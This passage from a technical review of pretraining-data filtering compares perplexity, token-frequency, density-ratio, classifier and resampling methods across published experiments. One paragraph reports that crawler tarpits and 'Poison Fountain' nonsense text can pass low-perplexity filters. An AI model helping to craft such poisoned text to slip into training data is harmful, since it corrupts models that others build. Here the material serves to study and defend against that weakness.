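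Selecting documents by perplexity worked best on the main measure, held-out perplexity. When a model with 52 billion parameters ranked the documents, training on the middle 50 percent improved held-out perplexity by 0.97 percent over training on everything, and training on the middle 30 percent improved it by 0.80 percent. Selections by EL2N and memorization did about as well as random selections of the same size. Training on the lowest-perplexity text gave the worst results, and they got worse as the scoring model grew.

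These gains are small and came with no reduction in training compute. Every 124-million-parameter model trained on about 33 billion tokens, which is about four passes over the full sample or about nine over a half-sized selection.

The gains also depended on a very large scoring model. The 52-billion-parameter model's selections led to a held-out perplexity 2.2 percent better than the best result with a 124-million-parameter scoring model. Since the large model's gain over no filtering was 0.97 percent, this implies that filtering with the small model did about 1 percent worse than not filtering. Among small scoring models, one trained on Wikipedia beat one trained on Common Crawl by 0.69 percent, which by the same arithmetic was not enough to match the unfiltered sample. A scoring model stopped at 55 percent of its planned training ranked text about as well as a finished one, but one stopped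 at 14 percent did not.

When the researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, the gain from filtering reached 1.5 percent. But some random selections also beat the full dataset at this size, so perplexity doesn't explain all of the gain. When they fine-tuned their smaller models on six language-understanding tasks, the middle half of the data by perplexity beat the full dataset on four. A selection by EL2N, which had done worse than perplexity on the main measure, scored highest on every task.

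### A small scoring model and two pools

In 2024, Ankner and colleagues tested the more practical setup, in which a small scoring model selects data for a much larger one. Their scoring model had 125 million parameters and trained on 26 billion tokens. The final models had 1 billion or 3 billion parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a fixed amount of compute. The researchers tested these models on 33 question-answering tasks and ran each experiment twice. They selected data from two quite different pools: the Pile, which is 16 percent general web scrapes, and Dolma, which is 81 percent Common Crawl.

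They first compared the three ranges using one-billion-parameter models and a keep fraction of 50 percent. The table lists their averages beside the C4 scores from Muennighoff and colleagues, who did not test the high range. The studies used different tasks, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Pool | Scoring model trained on | No filter | Lowest half | Middle half | Highest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
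| The Pile (Ankner and colleagues) | Part of the Pile | 13.73 | 9.56 | 13.50 | 15.62 |
| Dolma (Ankner and colleagues) | Part of Dolma | 13.84 | 12.96 | 15.35 | 14.52 |
| C4 (Muennighoff and colleagues) | Wikipedia | 22.2 | 24.7 | 24.0 | not tested |

The best range for each pool also helped models with 3 billion parameters. On the Pile, the high-perplexity range raised the average score from 18.63 to 20.67, and on Dolma the middle range raised it from 19.2 to 19.79. The filtered models matched the unfiltered models' final scores in 1.45 times fewer training steps on the Pile and 1.14 times fewer on Dolma. But scores on arithmetic, logic and similar symbolic problems, which were already low, fell from 4.88 to 2.91 on the Pile and from 4.4 to 3.3 on Dolma.

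The fraction of text kept mattered less than the perplexity range it came from. On the Pile, keeping 25 or 50 percent of the text gave almost the same average result, and keeping 75 percent still beat using no filter.

Ankner and colleagues expected better data to help more in longer training, but found no such effect when they trained one-billion-parameter models for 130 billion tokens, about five times the usual length. Filtering the Pile gave a gain of 1.74 points, compared with 1.89 in the shorter runs, and the gain on Dolma fell from 1.51 to 0.84. This fits the later finding by Mohri and colleagues that unfiltered data overtakes filtered data in long enough training.

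They also tested filtering when text was scarce, by shrinking each pool until training required several passes over it. A filter that keeps half the text doubles the number of passes. Filtering still helped when training took up to two passes over the unfiltered pool, or four over the filtered half, but the advantage disappeared with scarcer text. Without a filter, performance held steady for up to four passes, so filtered text could be repeated about as many times as unfiltered text before it became less useful.

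### Why the studies disagree about which text to keep

CCNet and the work that builds on it treat low perplexity as good, while Marion and colleagues and Ankner and colleagues found that the low-perplexity range was the worst to train on. Most of the conflict comes from what the scoring model was trained on. Low-perplexity pages resemble Wikipedia if the model was trained on Wikipedia, but if it was trained on the pool, they are typical or very repetitive pages, which add little. Ankner and colleagues described their own score as closer to an estimate of difficulty. A classifier avoids this ambiguity because its score is based on a density ratio that compares the reference set with the pool directly.

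That explanation doesn't cover every case. When de la Rosa, Ponferrada and colleagues (2022) built *BERTIN*, a Spanish language model, they used a 5-gram model trained on Wikipedia, as Wenzek and colleagues had. They nevertheless favoured the middle of the range, reasoning that very low perplexity marked short, repetitive text and very high perplexity marked poor text. In their best method, the chance of keeping a document falls smoothly with its distance from the median perplexity $m$:

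$$P(\text{keep}\mid x)=\alpha\,\exp\left(-\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(x)-m}{m}\right)^2\right)$$

They set α and β to draw about 50 million documents from a pool of 416 million. After training on short sequences, the model beat one trained on a random sample on three of four tasks, by 0.5 to 1.4 points. The gap was much larger after training on longer sequences, but the researchers had also reset part of the training procedure only for the filtered model. They did not test a sample weighted toward low perplexity, so their results show that favoring middle perplexities beat random sampling, but not whether it would have beaten favoring low ones. In tests by Marion and colleagues, filtering with a scoring model trained on Wikipedia also worked best when it kept the middle 70 percent.

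How clean the pool is probably matters too. In a dirty crawl, the hardest text to predict is mostly garbage, and removing it helps. Once rules have removed the garbage, more of the hardest text is unusual but worthwhile writing. This would explain why keeping low-perplexity text worked on OSCAR and keeping high-perplexity text worked on the Pile, but those two tests also used different scoring models. Muennighoff and colleagues applied one Wikipedia-trained scoring model to both C4 and the noisier OSCAR, with mixed results. With 2.8 billion parameters, keeping the lowest-perplexity quarter raised the average score by 0.7 points on OSCAR and 0.1 on C4, but with 4.2 billion parameters the gain was larger on C4. They did not test the high range on either pool, so the explanation remains unproven.

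The experiments by Marion and colleagues may have favoured documents with mid-range perplexity because they tested on text from the same snapshot as the pool. The middle of a distribution usually resembles the whole more than either end does.

### How much judgment the method still needs

The argument for perplexity is that it takes human taste out of data selection, but someone still has to choose which range of scores to keep. So far the only reliable way to choose has been to train a model on each option and compare the results. A wrong choice can be worse than no filter. On the Pile, models trained on the middle half of documents by perplexity scored slightly below those trained on the full pool, and models trained on the lowest half scored 4 points below them.

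The search also takes a lot of compute. For each pool, Ankner and colleagues compared six settings, including no filter, and trained two models with each. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a third as many tokens as a three-billion-parameter model takes about a ninth of the compute, so the twelve runs together took about a third more compute than training one of the larger models. Ankner and colleagues say they have no theory to predict the right setting for a new dataset. Their best evidence that the search is worthwhile is that settings found with the smaller models also worked for the larger ones.

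The perplexity baseline in *AutoData* keeps the middle band of scores because the pool had already been heavily filtered, a rule of thumb the paper credits to Ankner and colleagues. The evidence for this rule is thin, because both pools in their 2024 study had already been through basic filters and the middle band helped on only one of them.

For code, the right range is even less clear. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compared the perplexity of code samples with an estimate of how much each sample helped on particular programming tasks. Samples with middling perplexity generally seemed the least useful, the reverse of what *SynthCoder* assumed. On one task the estimated benefit rose steadily with perplexity, and on another it rose and then fell. All these differences were tiny, and the study concluded that perplexity was ineffective at finding useful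 training samples.

When developers choose the range by experiment, the benchmarks also play the role that the reference set plays in a classifier. Ankner and colleagues kept whichever text raised the average on 33 question-answering tasks, so a different set of tasks could have favoured a different range. For the Lucie dataset, developers instead inspected each scanned collection and set by hand the perplexity above which recognition errors became common. That is sensible, but it relies on human judgment of quality.

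### Bad text with good scores

Perplexity filters also misjudge repetitive text, which a language model can predict easily by copying what came before. Suppose a passage averages 4 bits per token, for a perplexity of 16. If a second copy follows and the model predicts it at half a bit per token, the average falls to 2.25 bits and the perplexity to about 4.8, so the score improves greatly without any improvement in the text. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) found this effect when repeating short spans inside sentences and when repeating whole texts two, three or four times.

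Web formatting can have a similar effect. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined tarpits, websites that feed crawlers pages of machine-made nonsense. The tags that format a web page are highly predictable, so nonsense with its tags left in got low perplexity. In one set of pages, 68.1 percent passed a perplexity filter with the tags in place and 1.2 percent passed without them. Real pipelines strip the tags first, so this failure should be rare in practice. But plain text from another source in the study, Poison Fountain, was more predictable than ordinary FineWeb pages under two larger language models, so a filter that keeps low-perplexity text would favour it.

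Keeping documents in the middle range of perplexity removes some of the predictable, low-quality text, along with any good writing that is easy to predict. Keeping the high range removes more of the predictable, low-quality text but lets in garbage that is hard to predict. A larger scoring model may rank text better, as Marion and colleagues found, but it takes more compute.

Even small neural scoring models can require too much compute. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* reports that a perplexity filter took 216 GPU hours on a pool of 6.3 billion tokens, 160 to train the 137-million-parameter scoring model and 56 to score the pool. At that scoring rate, the 240-trillion-token pool from Li and colleagues would take about 2 million hours on the same kind of GPU, or about 280,000 if rules first cut the pool to 13 percent. The 5-gram models avoid this problem, and in the 2019 pipeline,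 scoring took about 13 percent of the processor time in its stage.

### Counting tokens instead of running a model

*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) proposes replacing the scoring model with token frequencies. It draws on the linguistic observation that the most frequent tokens in a language are mostly function words such as "the" and "is", while names and other content words are rarer. Ordinary prose mixes the two in fairly steady proportions, so a document with an unusual mixture is probably not ordinary prose.

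The filter first counts how often each token $t$ occurs in the pool and divides by the total to get its frequency $p(t)$. It then computes two numbers for each document:

$$\mu(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p(t_j),\qquad \sigma(x)=\operatorname{std}_j\,p(t_j)$$

μ is the average log-frequency of the document's tokens, and σ is how much their frequencies vary. The filter discards the documents whose μ or σ is farthest from the pool's median. Documents with an extremely high μ consisted mostly of line breaks and spaces, and those with an extremely low μ were full of special characters or foreign text. Many documents with an extreme σ were lists of nouns without sentences.

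The researchers kept half of a 6.3-billion-token sample of Dolma and trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on it. The average score over 20 benchmarks was 5.78 without the extra filter, 8.22 with a perplexity filter that kept the middle half, and 9.20 with a token-frequency filter. Models with 137 million parameters ranked the same way, scoring 4.96, 5.26 and 6.65. Frequency filtering also lowered scores on symbolic problem solving less than perplexity filtering did. On those tasks, the larger model scored 13.22 without a filter, 11.13 with the frequency filter and 7.91 with the perplexity filter.

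This is a second piece of evidence that middle-range perplexity filtering helps on Dolma. The frequency filter's lead is less secure because it depends on which tokenizer splits the text before counting. Switching to T5's tokenizer lowered the frequency filter's average to 8.11, just under the perplexity filter's score, while the Llama 3 tokenizer raised it to 9.39.

The frequency filter took 15 minutes and needed no GPU, while the perplexity filter took 27 hours on eight GPUs running at once. The frequency filter was therefore about 100 times faster by elapsed time. The paper describes it as over 1,000 times faster, but that figure uses the perplexity filter's total time across all eight GPUs.

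The paper presents token frequency as an approximation to perplexity. By Bayes' rule, the log-probability of a token given the preceding text is

$$\log p(t_j\mid c_j)=\log p(t_j)+\log p(c_j\mid t_j)-\log p(c_j)$$

where $c_j$ is the preceding text. Averaging the first term over the document gives exactly μ. The paper argues that σ loosely tracks the second term, and it leaves out the third, although that varies from token to token. So the formula makes the resemblance plausible without showing that it is close. In practice, when each method discarded the most extreme 10 percent of a Dolma sample, nearly half of the documents that perplexity discarded were also extreme on μ.

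With frequency counts, as with a scoring model trained on the pool, the text treated as normal depends on what the pool already contains. When the researchers added Chinese text equal to 1 percent of an English pool, the filter marked nearly all of it as noise, and above 20 percent it treated most of it as normal. The researchers consider this an advantage, because a model can't learn a language from a handful of pages. Adding code to the text used for counting raised the average from 9.20 to 9.48, so a developer can change the counts to protect a minority of documents, but this too requires deciding which documents to value.

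Counting also misses nonsense that has an ordinary mix of common and rare words, because it ignores word order. Perplexity can catch that kind of text, and the paper suggests that developers could use both filters.

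## What the two kinds of score measure

Users of reference-set filters usually take a good score to mean that a page resembles good text. Recent work from Apple suggests that a good classifier score reflects a lack of noise more than similarity to the reference set. Ankner and colleagues treated perplexity more as a measure of difficulty.

If the score measures resemblance, a stricter cutoff should bring the selected text closer to the reference set. If it measures the absence of noise, a stricter cutoff should stop helping once the noise is gone. If it measures difficulty, the best text to keep depends on what the model can already predict. Some of these predictions follow from the mathematics, and the rest need experiments.

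### What an ideal classifier ranks by

Write $p_H(x)$ for the probability of document $x$ under the distribution that produced the reference set, and $p_L(x)$ for its probability under the distribution of the pool. The letters stand for "high quality" and "low quality", although $p_L$ describes everything in the pool, good pages included. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of documents from each. For a document picked at random from this mixture, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it came from the reference set:

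$$s(x)=\frac{p_H(x)}{p_H(x)+p_L(x)}=\frac{r(x)}{1+r(x)},\qquad r(x)=\frac{p_H(x)}{p_L(x)}$$

An ideal classifier would output exactly $r/(1+r)$. This fraction rises with $r$, so ranking documents by $s$ is the same as ranking them by the density ratio $r$. If the mixture is unequal, with reference documents making up a share $\pi$ of the training examples, the score becomes $\pi r/(\pi r+1-\pi)$, which also rises with $r$, so the ranking stays the same.

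In practice, $p_L$ describes whatever text supplied the negative examples, so switching to harder negatives changes the ranking. The derivation doesn't cover filters like FineWeb-Edu's, which predict a large model's rating of a page rather than whether the page came from a particular collection.

A perplexity filter uses only one of the two probabilities. The logarithm of perplexity is $-\frac1n\log p(x)$ for a document of $n$ tokens. Keeping low-perplexity documents under a model trained on curated text therefore means ranking by $p_H$ alone, adjusted for length. With a model trained on the pool, it means ranking by $p_L$ alone. The two kinds of score are related by a simple identity:

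$$\frac1n\log p_H(x)=\frac1n\log r(x)+\frac1n\log p_L(x)$$

Perplexity under a curated-text model depends on both how much more the document resembles the reference set than the pool and how easily a model of the pool can predict it. A document can get a good score because of either one.

### Three documents, two rankings

This example uses three invented documents: an encyclopedia entry, a forum post written in dialect, and a cookie notice that a faulty page repeats twenty times. One language model has trained on the reference set and another on the pool. The table gives invented average log-probabilities per token (natural log) and the resulting perplexities.

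| Document | $\frac1n\log p_H$ | $\frac1n\log p_L$ | Perplexity, reference model | Perplexity, pool model | Difference, H minus L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entry | −3.0 | −3.6 | 20.1 | 36.6 | +0.6 |
| Dialect forum post | −4.8 | −4.3 | 121.5 | 73.7 | −0.5 |
| Repeated boilerplate | −2.9 | −1.0 | 18.2 | 2.7 | −1.9 |

A filter that keeps low-perplexity text would rank the boilerplate first under either model, but ranking by the difference between the two models' scores puts it last. The boilerplate is 2.5 points worse than the encyclopedia entry on the density ratio but 2.6 points easier for the pool model, so it ranks slightly ahead on perplexity under the reference model.

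The low values for boilerplate are realistic even for a model that has never seen a cookie notice. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found that after enough repeats, models assigned a probability near one even to a sentence of random tokens.

Filtering with the pool model selects the encyclopedia entry if we keep the middle of the range and the forum post if we keep the top. Ranking by the difference favours the entry and places the forum post lower because dialect is more common in the pool than in the reference set. None of the six log-probabilities depends on whether the post is well informed.

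### Does subtracting the pool's score help?

Researchers in machine translation ran into this problem long before anyone trained large language models on Common Crawl. They needed language models for a particular kind of text and had little of it, so they searched larger collections for similar sentences, and some ranked sentences by perplexity under a model of the target text. Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, proposed subtracting a second score. They kept a sentence $s$ if

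$$H_I(s)-H_N(s)<T$$

where $H_I$ is the average negative log-probability per word under a model of the target text, and $H_N$ is the same quantity under a model of a random sample from the general collection. This is the per-word log density ratio with its sign reversed.

Their justification also uses Bayes' rule. It assumes that the general collection contains a hidden portion with the same distribution as the target text. The probability that a sentence belongs to this portion is its density ratio multiplied by the portion's share of the collection. That share is unknown but the same for every sentence, so it affects only where the cutoff should go. Moore and Lewis tried eight cutoffs and measured which worked best.

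Their target was the proceedings of the European Parliament, with 48 million training tokens, and their general collection was Gigaword, with 3.4 billion tokens. A model trained on all of Gigaword had a perplexity of 135 on held-out parliamentary text. Selecting sentences by perplexity under the parliamentary model alone lowered this to 124 at best, using 36 percent of the collection. Selecting by the difference lowered it to 101, using less than 7 percent.

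A comparison using neural networks gave a similar result. In *CoLoR-Filter*, Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a 150-million-parameter model on 3.1 billion tokens of C4, then trained a copy further on 7.4 million tokens of questions and correct answers from eight benchmarks. They scored each sequence in C4 by how much lower its loss was under the copy than under the original, and kept one in 16. New models trained on this selection averaged 49.1 percent on held-out questions from the same benchmarks, against 46.3 for models trained on random text. Ranking by the copy's loss alone, without the subtraction, gave 46.0, which was no better than random text.

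In both experiments, researchers selected text for a specific target and tested on that target. The results show that the density ratio is better than $p_H$ at finding target-like text, but they don't show whether such text is good general training data.

The method also needs a target that differs from the pool. Axelrod (2017), in *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data*, pointed out that if the two come from the same distribution, every sentence has a difference of zero and the sentences can't be ranked. Brandfonbrener and colleagues saw no gain when they used a sample of C4 as the target for selecting from C4. Axelrod also criticised the Moore-Lewis score for favouring long sentences full of words unknown to both models. Plain perplexity catches some noise better than the difference does. If neither model can predict a string of gibberish, for example, its perplexity would be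 very high, but the difference may be small.

The paired KenLM models from Kim and colleagues, one trained on good text and the other on spam and Twitter posts, also use subtraction. The combined score is

$$\alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{good}}(x)-\mu_{\text{good}}}{\sigma_{\text{good}}}-(1-\alpha)\,\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{bad}}(x)-\mu_{\text{bad}}}{\sigma_{\text{bad}}}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each model's perplexities and α is 0.7. Low values are good. This isn't quite a density ratio, since it subtracts perplexities instead of their logarithms and gives them unequal weights. The second model also represents known bad text and not the pool, so a page loses points for resembling spam or tweets, and ordinary web prose carries no such penalty.

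To test the pair, the researchers had each filter keep its best 30 percent of pages, then checked how many of the pages with a FineWeb-Edu score of at least 2.5 it had kept. A KenLM model trained on Wikipedia kept 55.3 percent of those pages, the "good" model alone kept 70.6 percent, and the pair kept 81.9 percent. A fastText classifier trained on the same good and bad text kept 74.6 percent. Adding hate speech and profanity to the bad model's training text lowered the pair's figure to 79.1 percent, which the researchers attribute to how little such text resembles ordinary web pages. They didn't train a language model on the filtered data, so these numbers measure only how closely each filter agrees with the FineWeb-Edu classifier about which pages are educational.

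### Whole documents and imperfect features

The worked example used averages per token, but a classifier scores a whole document. A document's log density ratio is the average per-token difference multiplied by the number of tokens. A 10-token boilerplate notice at −1.9 per token has a log ratio of −19, and a 100-token forum post at −0.5 per token has a log ratio of −50. The notice now outranks the post, although it is much less like the reference set per token.

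In a sample of 1,000 sentences, Moore and Lewis found a correlation of −0.92 between sentence length and the unadjusted log ratio, compared with 0.04 for the per-word version. Selecting by the unadjusted ratio gave mostly very short sentences and did no significantly better than selecting at random. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports that a newer method, which adds up log ratios, also favors short documents, and tests a version that averages them.

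Real classifiers only estimate the density ratio from a few hundred features, which determine the differences they can detect. Word counts, for example, leave out word order. The accuracy of the estimate also depends on the training examples. With one popular reference set, a classifier learned to prefer short documents.

### Cutting the ranking or resampling from it

Two developers can compute the same density ratio and still end up with different training data. Most reference-set filters keep every document above a cutoff. Importance resampling instead draws documents at random from the pool, giving each a chance proportional to its ratio. Since $p_L(x)\,r(x)=p_H(x)$, the documents drawn in this way follow the reference distribution. A cutoff $\tau$ gives something else:

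$$p_{\text{kept}}(x)\;\propto\; p_L(x)\,\mathbf 1[r(x)\ge\tau]\;=\;p_H(x)\,\frac{\mathbf 1[r(x)\ge\tau]}{r(x)}$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The formula shows that a cutoff filters the reference distribution as well as the pool. It removes every kind of reference text whose ratio is below $\tau$ and reduces the weight of the kinds with the highest ratios.

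Suppose the reference set is 60 percent news articles and 40 percent questions with answers, while the pool is 30 percent news, 2 percent questions and 68 percent other pages. The ratio of reference share to pool share is 2 for news and 20 for questions. Resampling by this ratio gives the reference mixture of 60 to 40. A cutoff that keeps the highest-scoring 32 percent of the pool removes the other pages and leaves about 94 percent news and 6 percent questions, which is closer to the reference set than the pool was. A cutoff that keeps only 2 percent also removes the news, which makes up most of the reference set, so the remaining data is further from the reference set than after the first cutoff.

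*Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (Xie, Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) introduces a resampling method called DSIR. It hashes the single words and adjacent word pairs in each document into 10,000 slots and counts how many land in each. It estimates how common each slot is in the target and in the pool, then multiplies the estimates for the document's words and pairs to get its probability under the target, $p_H$, and under the pool, $p_L$. The document's weight is $p_H/p_L$. Selecting 100 million documents from the Pile took 4.5 hours on one 96-core machine.

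In one test with Wikipedia and books as the target, the researchers trained small BERT-type models, which fill in missing words, on text selected from the Pile. The models' average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, was 82.3 percent with resampling, 81.4 when DSIR took the documents with the highest weights, and 80.3 with random text. Two of the eight GLUE tasks used account for about nine-tenths of resampling's lead over taking the highest weights, so the benefit is not broad.

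Xie and colleagues also converted a fastText classifier's score $s$ into a ratio, $s/(1-s)$, and used it to resample documents. On eight classification tasks about papers, news and reviews, this method averaged 83.2, compared with 82.9 for the random cutoff that GPT-3 used. DSIR's count-based estimate averaged 83.8. Taking the classifier's top-scoring documents without randomness averaged 83.7, so choosing between a cutoff and resampling made little difference for narrow targets like these.

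Among eight selection methods, those that brought the data's word statistics closer to the target's generally led to better task performance, with a correlation of 0.82. This is good evidence for the resemblance reading, but each target was the unlabelled text of the task used for testing.

Grangier, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered Importance Sampling*, replaced word counts with clusters in a method called CRISP. It takes four steps:

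1. Cut the pool into passages of 1,024 tokens and compute an embedding for each.
2. Group the embeddings into clusters, usually about 260,000.
3. Count what share of the reference set falls in each cluster.
4. For each training example, pick a cluster with that probability, then pick a random pool passage from it.

The method assumes that reference text and pool text in the same cluster are interchangeable. This is implausible with few clusters, because each one covers many kinds of writing. With too many, the counts reflect chance features of a small reference set. At 16.7 million clusters, the model did better on the benchmark questions that guided the selection than on new questions from the same benchmark.

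CRISP is very effective when the reference set comes from the test itself. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on unselected web text scored 58.4 percent on ARC-Easy, the easier part of ARC. Selecting with ARC's own training questions raised this to 71.3. CRISP also beat selection by a classifier with a cutoff on all the multiple-choice tests. But selecting for one target can lower scores on others. The ARC selection lowered the MMLU score from 30.1 to 28.9, and a selection aimed at judging solutions to mathematics and programming problems cut the ARC-Easy score to 42.4.

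### Better answers with a worse match

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, tested directly whether a classifier with a cutoff makes training data more like its reference set. They filtered RedPajama-V2, a web collection of 32 trillion tokens, using classifiers trained with five reference sets. They kept varying shares of the collection and trained 350-million-parameter models on the text they kept. Every model had enough text to train without repeating any, so a shortage of data can't explain the results.

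Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as the filter became stricter. The exception was a reference set of mathematical web pages, where the strictest setting did worse, probably because the selected text was too specialised. The researchers also measured each model's loss on the reference set itself, which should keep falling if stricter filtering selects text more like the reference set. It did so only when the reference set was ARC-Easy. For the other four sets, it fell and then rose. With two of them, OpenOrca (a collection of instructions and model-written responses) and KnowledgePile (about a million documents selected from public web collections for their knowledge content), models trained with the strictest filters predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool.

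To see where the loss came from, they divided KnowledgePile into ten parts by classifier score. Stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the highest-scoring part and sharply raised it on the lowest-scoring part, as the formula for a cutoff predicts. They then continued training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the top tenth of KnowledgePile, and its ARC-Easy score improved. The same amount of training on all of KnowledgePile did not help.

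Nait Saada and colleagues describe this as giving more weight to reference documents that are far from the pool. This is true when comparing kept documents with discarded ones, but among the kept documents, their formula gives the most weight to those just above the cutoff.

They treat a higher loss on the reference set as a sign that the training data has moved away from it, but this follows exactly only for a model that can learn its training distribution perfectly. A model with 350 million parameters can't, so part of any change in loss may reflect how easily it learns different kinds of text. A real shift in the data is more likely, though, because the losses rose for some of the ten parts and fell for others.

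They also compared the classifier with CRISP. With OpenOrca as the reference set, CRISP gave a lower loss on OpenOrca, but the classifier gave better benchmark accuracy. With ARC-Easy as the reference set, CRISP did better on both loss and accuracy. This fits the earlier results, in which resampling worked best when the target was also the test. For general training data, the classifier's failure to copy OpenOrca seems to have helped.

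The paper claims that training on filtered text can work better than training on the reference set used to filter it, even when that reference set is very large. The researchers first used OpenOrca to select the top 20 percent of the pool as a new reference set. They then trained a second classifier with this set as its positive examples and used it to select the top 1 percent of the pool. A model trained on that 1 percent reached 53.8 percent accuracy, against 50.1 percent for a model trained directly on the new reference set.

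The claim is weaker than it sounds because the "reference set" in this comparison is a fifth of a web crawl. The experiment shows that the top 1 percent under a second classifier beats the top 20 percent under the first, and the paper had already found that stricter filtering usually raises accuracy. The study had no equally large collection of textbooks or carefully written instructions, so it couldn't test whether filtered web pages beat one.

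The small scale of the experiments also limits the conclusion. Most of the models have 350 million parameters and were trained on about 8 billion tokens, and the researchers mainly used ARC-Easy because models that small can beat random guessing on it. ARC-Easy tests school science, which gives an advantage to filters that favour explanatory text. Results on the other benchmarks were noisier, and no reference set was best on all of them. Mohri and colleagues found that the larger the model, the earlier in training unfiltered data overtook filtered data, so a strict cutoff that helps a small model may not help a large one.

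The mismatch with the reference set has stronger evidence, since it appeared with four different reference sets and agrees with the mathematics. The paper's advice that filtering is mainly useful for removing bad data, not for finding a "golden" subset, has less support because in its own ARC-Easy results, accuracy usually kept rising as filtering got stricter, well after the obvious junk would have been removed.

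### Is a higher score a cleaner text?

Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a test of whether a score measures quality at all. Take two datasets, one supposedly clean and one dirty, and train a model on each for the same number of tokens. The clean set is "better data-conditioned" if its model has the lower loss on the dirty data:

$$\mathcal L(\theta_{\text{clean}},D_{\text{dirty}})\;\le\;\mathcal L(\theta_{\text{dirty}},D_{\text{dirty}})$$

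Here $\theta$ stands for the trained model. With perfect training this could hardly happen, because training on a kind of text is the best way to learn to predict it. In practice, training is imperfect and noise slows learning, so a model can learn more about noisy text by training on a clean version of it.

The researchers first applied the test to artificial noise. They made versions of RedPajama-V2 in which a varying share of the documents had their tokens shuffled into random order. Models trained on data with a smaller shuffled share generally did better on data with a larger share than models trained on that data. The exception was training on data with no shuffling, which did not help with shuffled text, presumably because the model had never seen any. The pattern held for models from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

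Classifier scores failed the test. With OpenOrca as the reference set, the researchers grouped pool documents into bands by score and trained a model on each band. If the score measured cleanliness, models trained on higher bands should have done better on lower bands, as happened with the shuffled data. The researchers found no such overall order.

A filter that fails this test can still be useful. A model trained on physics articles will predict recipes worse than a model trained on recipes, though neither kind of text is noise. The failure suggests that classifier scores partly track subject and style, so higher-scoring text differs in kind as well as in cleanliness.

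The results were clearest for the bands at the two ends. Models trained on average-scoring text predicted the bottom 30 percent better than models trained on that band did, as one would expect if the band is full of noise. They also predicted the top 5 percent better than models trained on the top 5 percent, and the researchers suggest this is because the average bands are more diverse. If so, a low classifier score indicates noise, but near the top of the ranking a higher score indicates a narrower kind of text.

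## Which kind of filter trains the better model

A classifier filter is worth using if it leads to a better model, even if a high score marks narrower text rather than cleaner text. A reference-set filter did best in the main controlled test, but its lead over perplexity was small. Other comparisons gave different answers, and the researchers usually changed the reference set and the method together.

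### The DataComp-LM comparison

Li and colleagues ran the broadest test. They took a 1.64-trillion-token sample of their pool, cleaned it with the RefinedWeb rules and applied a different filter for each model. Every model had 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 28.8 billion tokens with the same settings.

| Filter | Basis of the ranking | CORE | Average over all 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | none | 27.5 | 14.6 |
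| fastText classifier | Resemblance to OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 30.2 | 15.4 |
| Top-k average logits | Confidence of a small language model | 29.2 | 14.7 |
| Perplexity | Low perplexity under the same small model | 29.0 | 15.0 |
| AskLLM | A chat model's opinion of the page | 28.6 | 14.3 |
| Classifier on embeddings | Resemblance to a reference set | 27.2 | 14.0 |
| SemDedup | Similarity in meaning to other pages | 27.1 | 13.8 |
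| PageRank, top 20% | Links from other websites | 26.1 | 12.9 |

The small language model was a transformer with 154 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. The top-k method averages that model's k highest raw scores at each word, which indicates its confidence that the right word is among k reasonable choices. AskLLM asks a chat model whether a page is suitable for pretraining and uses the probability of a "yes" as the score. Li and colleagues tried several chat models, prompts and text lengths for AskLLM and reported the best combination.

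The fastText classifier raised CORE by 2.7 points over the rules alone, and the perplexity filter raised it by 1.5. Over all 53 tasks, the gains were 0.8 and 0.4 points. The perplexity filter's gain was about half of the fastText classifier's on both measures. The embedding-based classifier did worse than the rules alone and worse than every filter that used a language model's scores, including the perplexity filter.

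### Two changes at once

The fastText classifier and the perplexity filter used different reference sets as well as different methods. The classifier favoured text resembling instructions, answers and simple explanations, while the perplexity model learned from encyclopedic, literary and academic writing. In the separate test with 6.9-billion-parameter models, changing only the classifier's reference set changed the CORE score by up to 6.3 points, about five times the classifier's 1.2-point lead over the perplexity filter.

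Perplexity may also make better use of a conventional reference set. In that separate test, classifiers trained on Wikipedia, or on a mixture of Wikipedia, web pages and books, did worse than no classifier. The perplexity model was trained on a broadly similar mixture, yet its filter gained 1.5 points. This may be because perplexity under a curated-text model also favours text that is easy to predict from the pool, which keeps the selection closer to ordinary web writing. A strict cutoff on the density ratio does not favour ordinary text in this way. This evidence is weak, though, because the two tests used different model sizes and learning rates.

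To separate the effect of the filtering method from that of the reference set, researchers would need to train a perplexity model on OpenHermes and ELI5, train a classifier on Wikipedia, books and papers, and compare all four combinations of method and reference set on one pool. Kim and colleagues came close by training both kinds of filter on the same text, but they did not train a language model on the filtered data.

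The table is harder to interpret because neither the main text nor the appendix on filters gives the share of documents that the perplexity filter kept or the positive examples for the embedding classifier. The embedding classifier's low score could therefore reflect a poor reference set rather than a weakness of embeddings. Li and colleagues also tried several reference sets, cutoffs and feature types for the fastText classifier, but they report only one perplexity filter, which kept the low range. Ankner and colleagues found that the low range was the worst choice when the scoring model had trained on the pool. Li and colleagues do not report whether the middle range would have done better here.

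Chance could also account for part of the classifier's lead over perplexity. Li and colleagues report CORE scores for 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on DCLM-Baseline of 30.2 in a study of training settings and 31.1 in a study of added sources. This 0.9-point gap may come from a change in deduplication or from random variation, but it is three-quarters the size of that lead. Turki and colleagues saw shifts of a similar size when they drew new training examples for a classifier.

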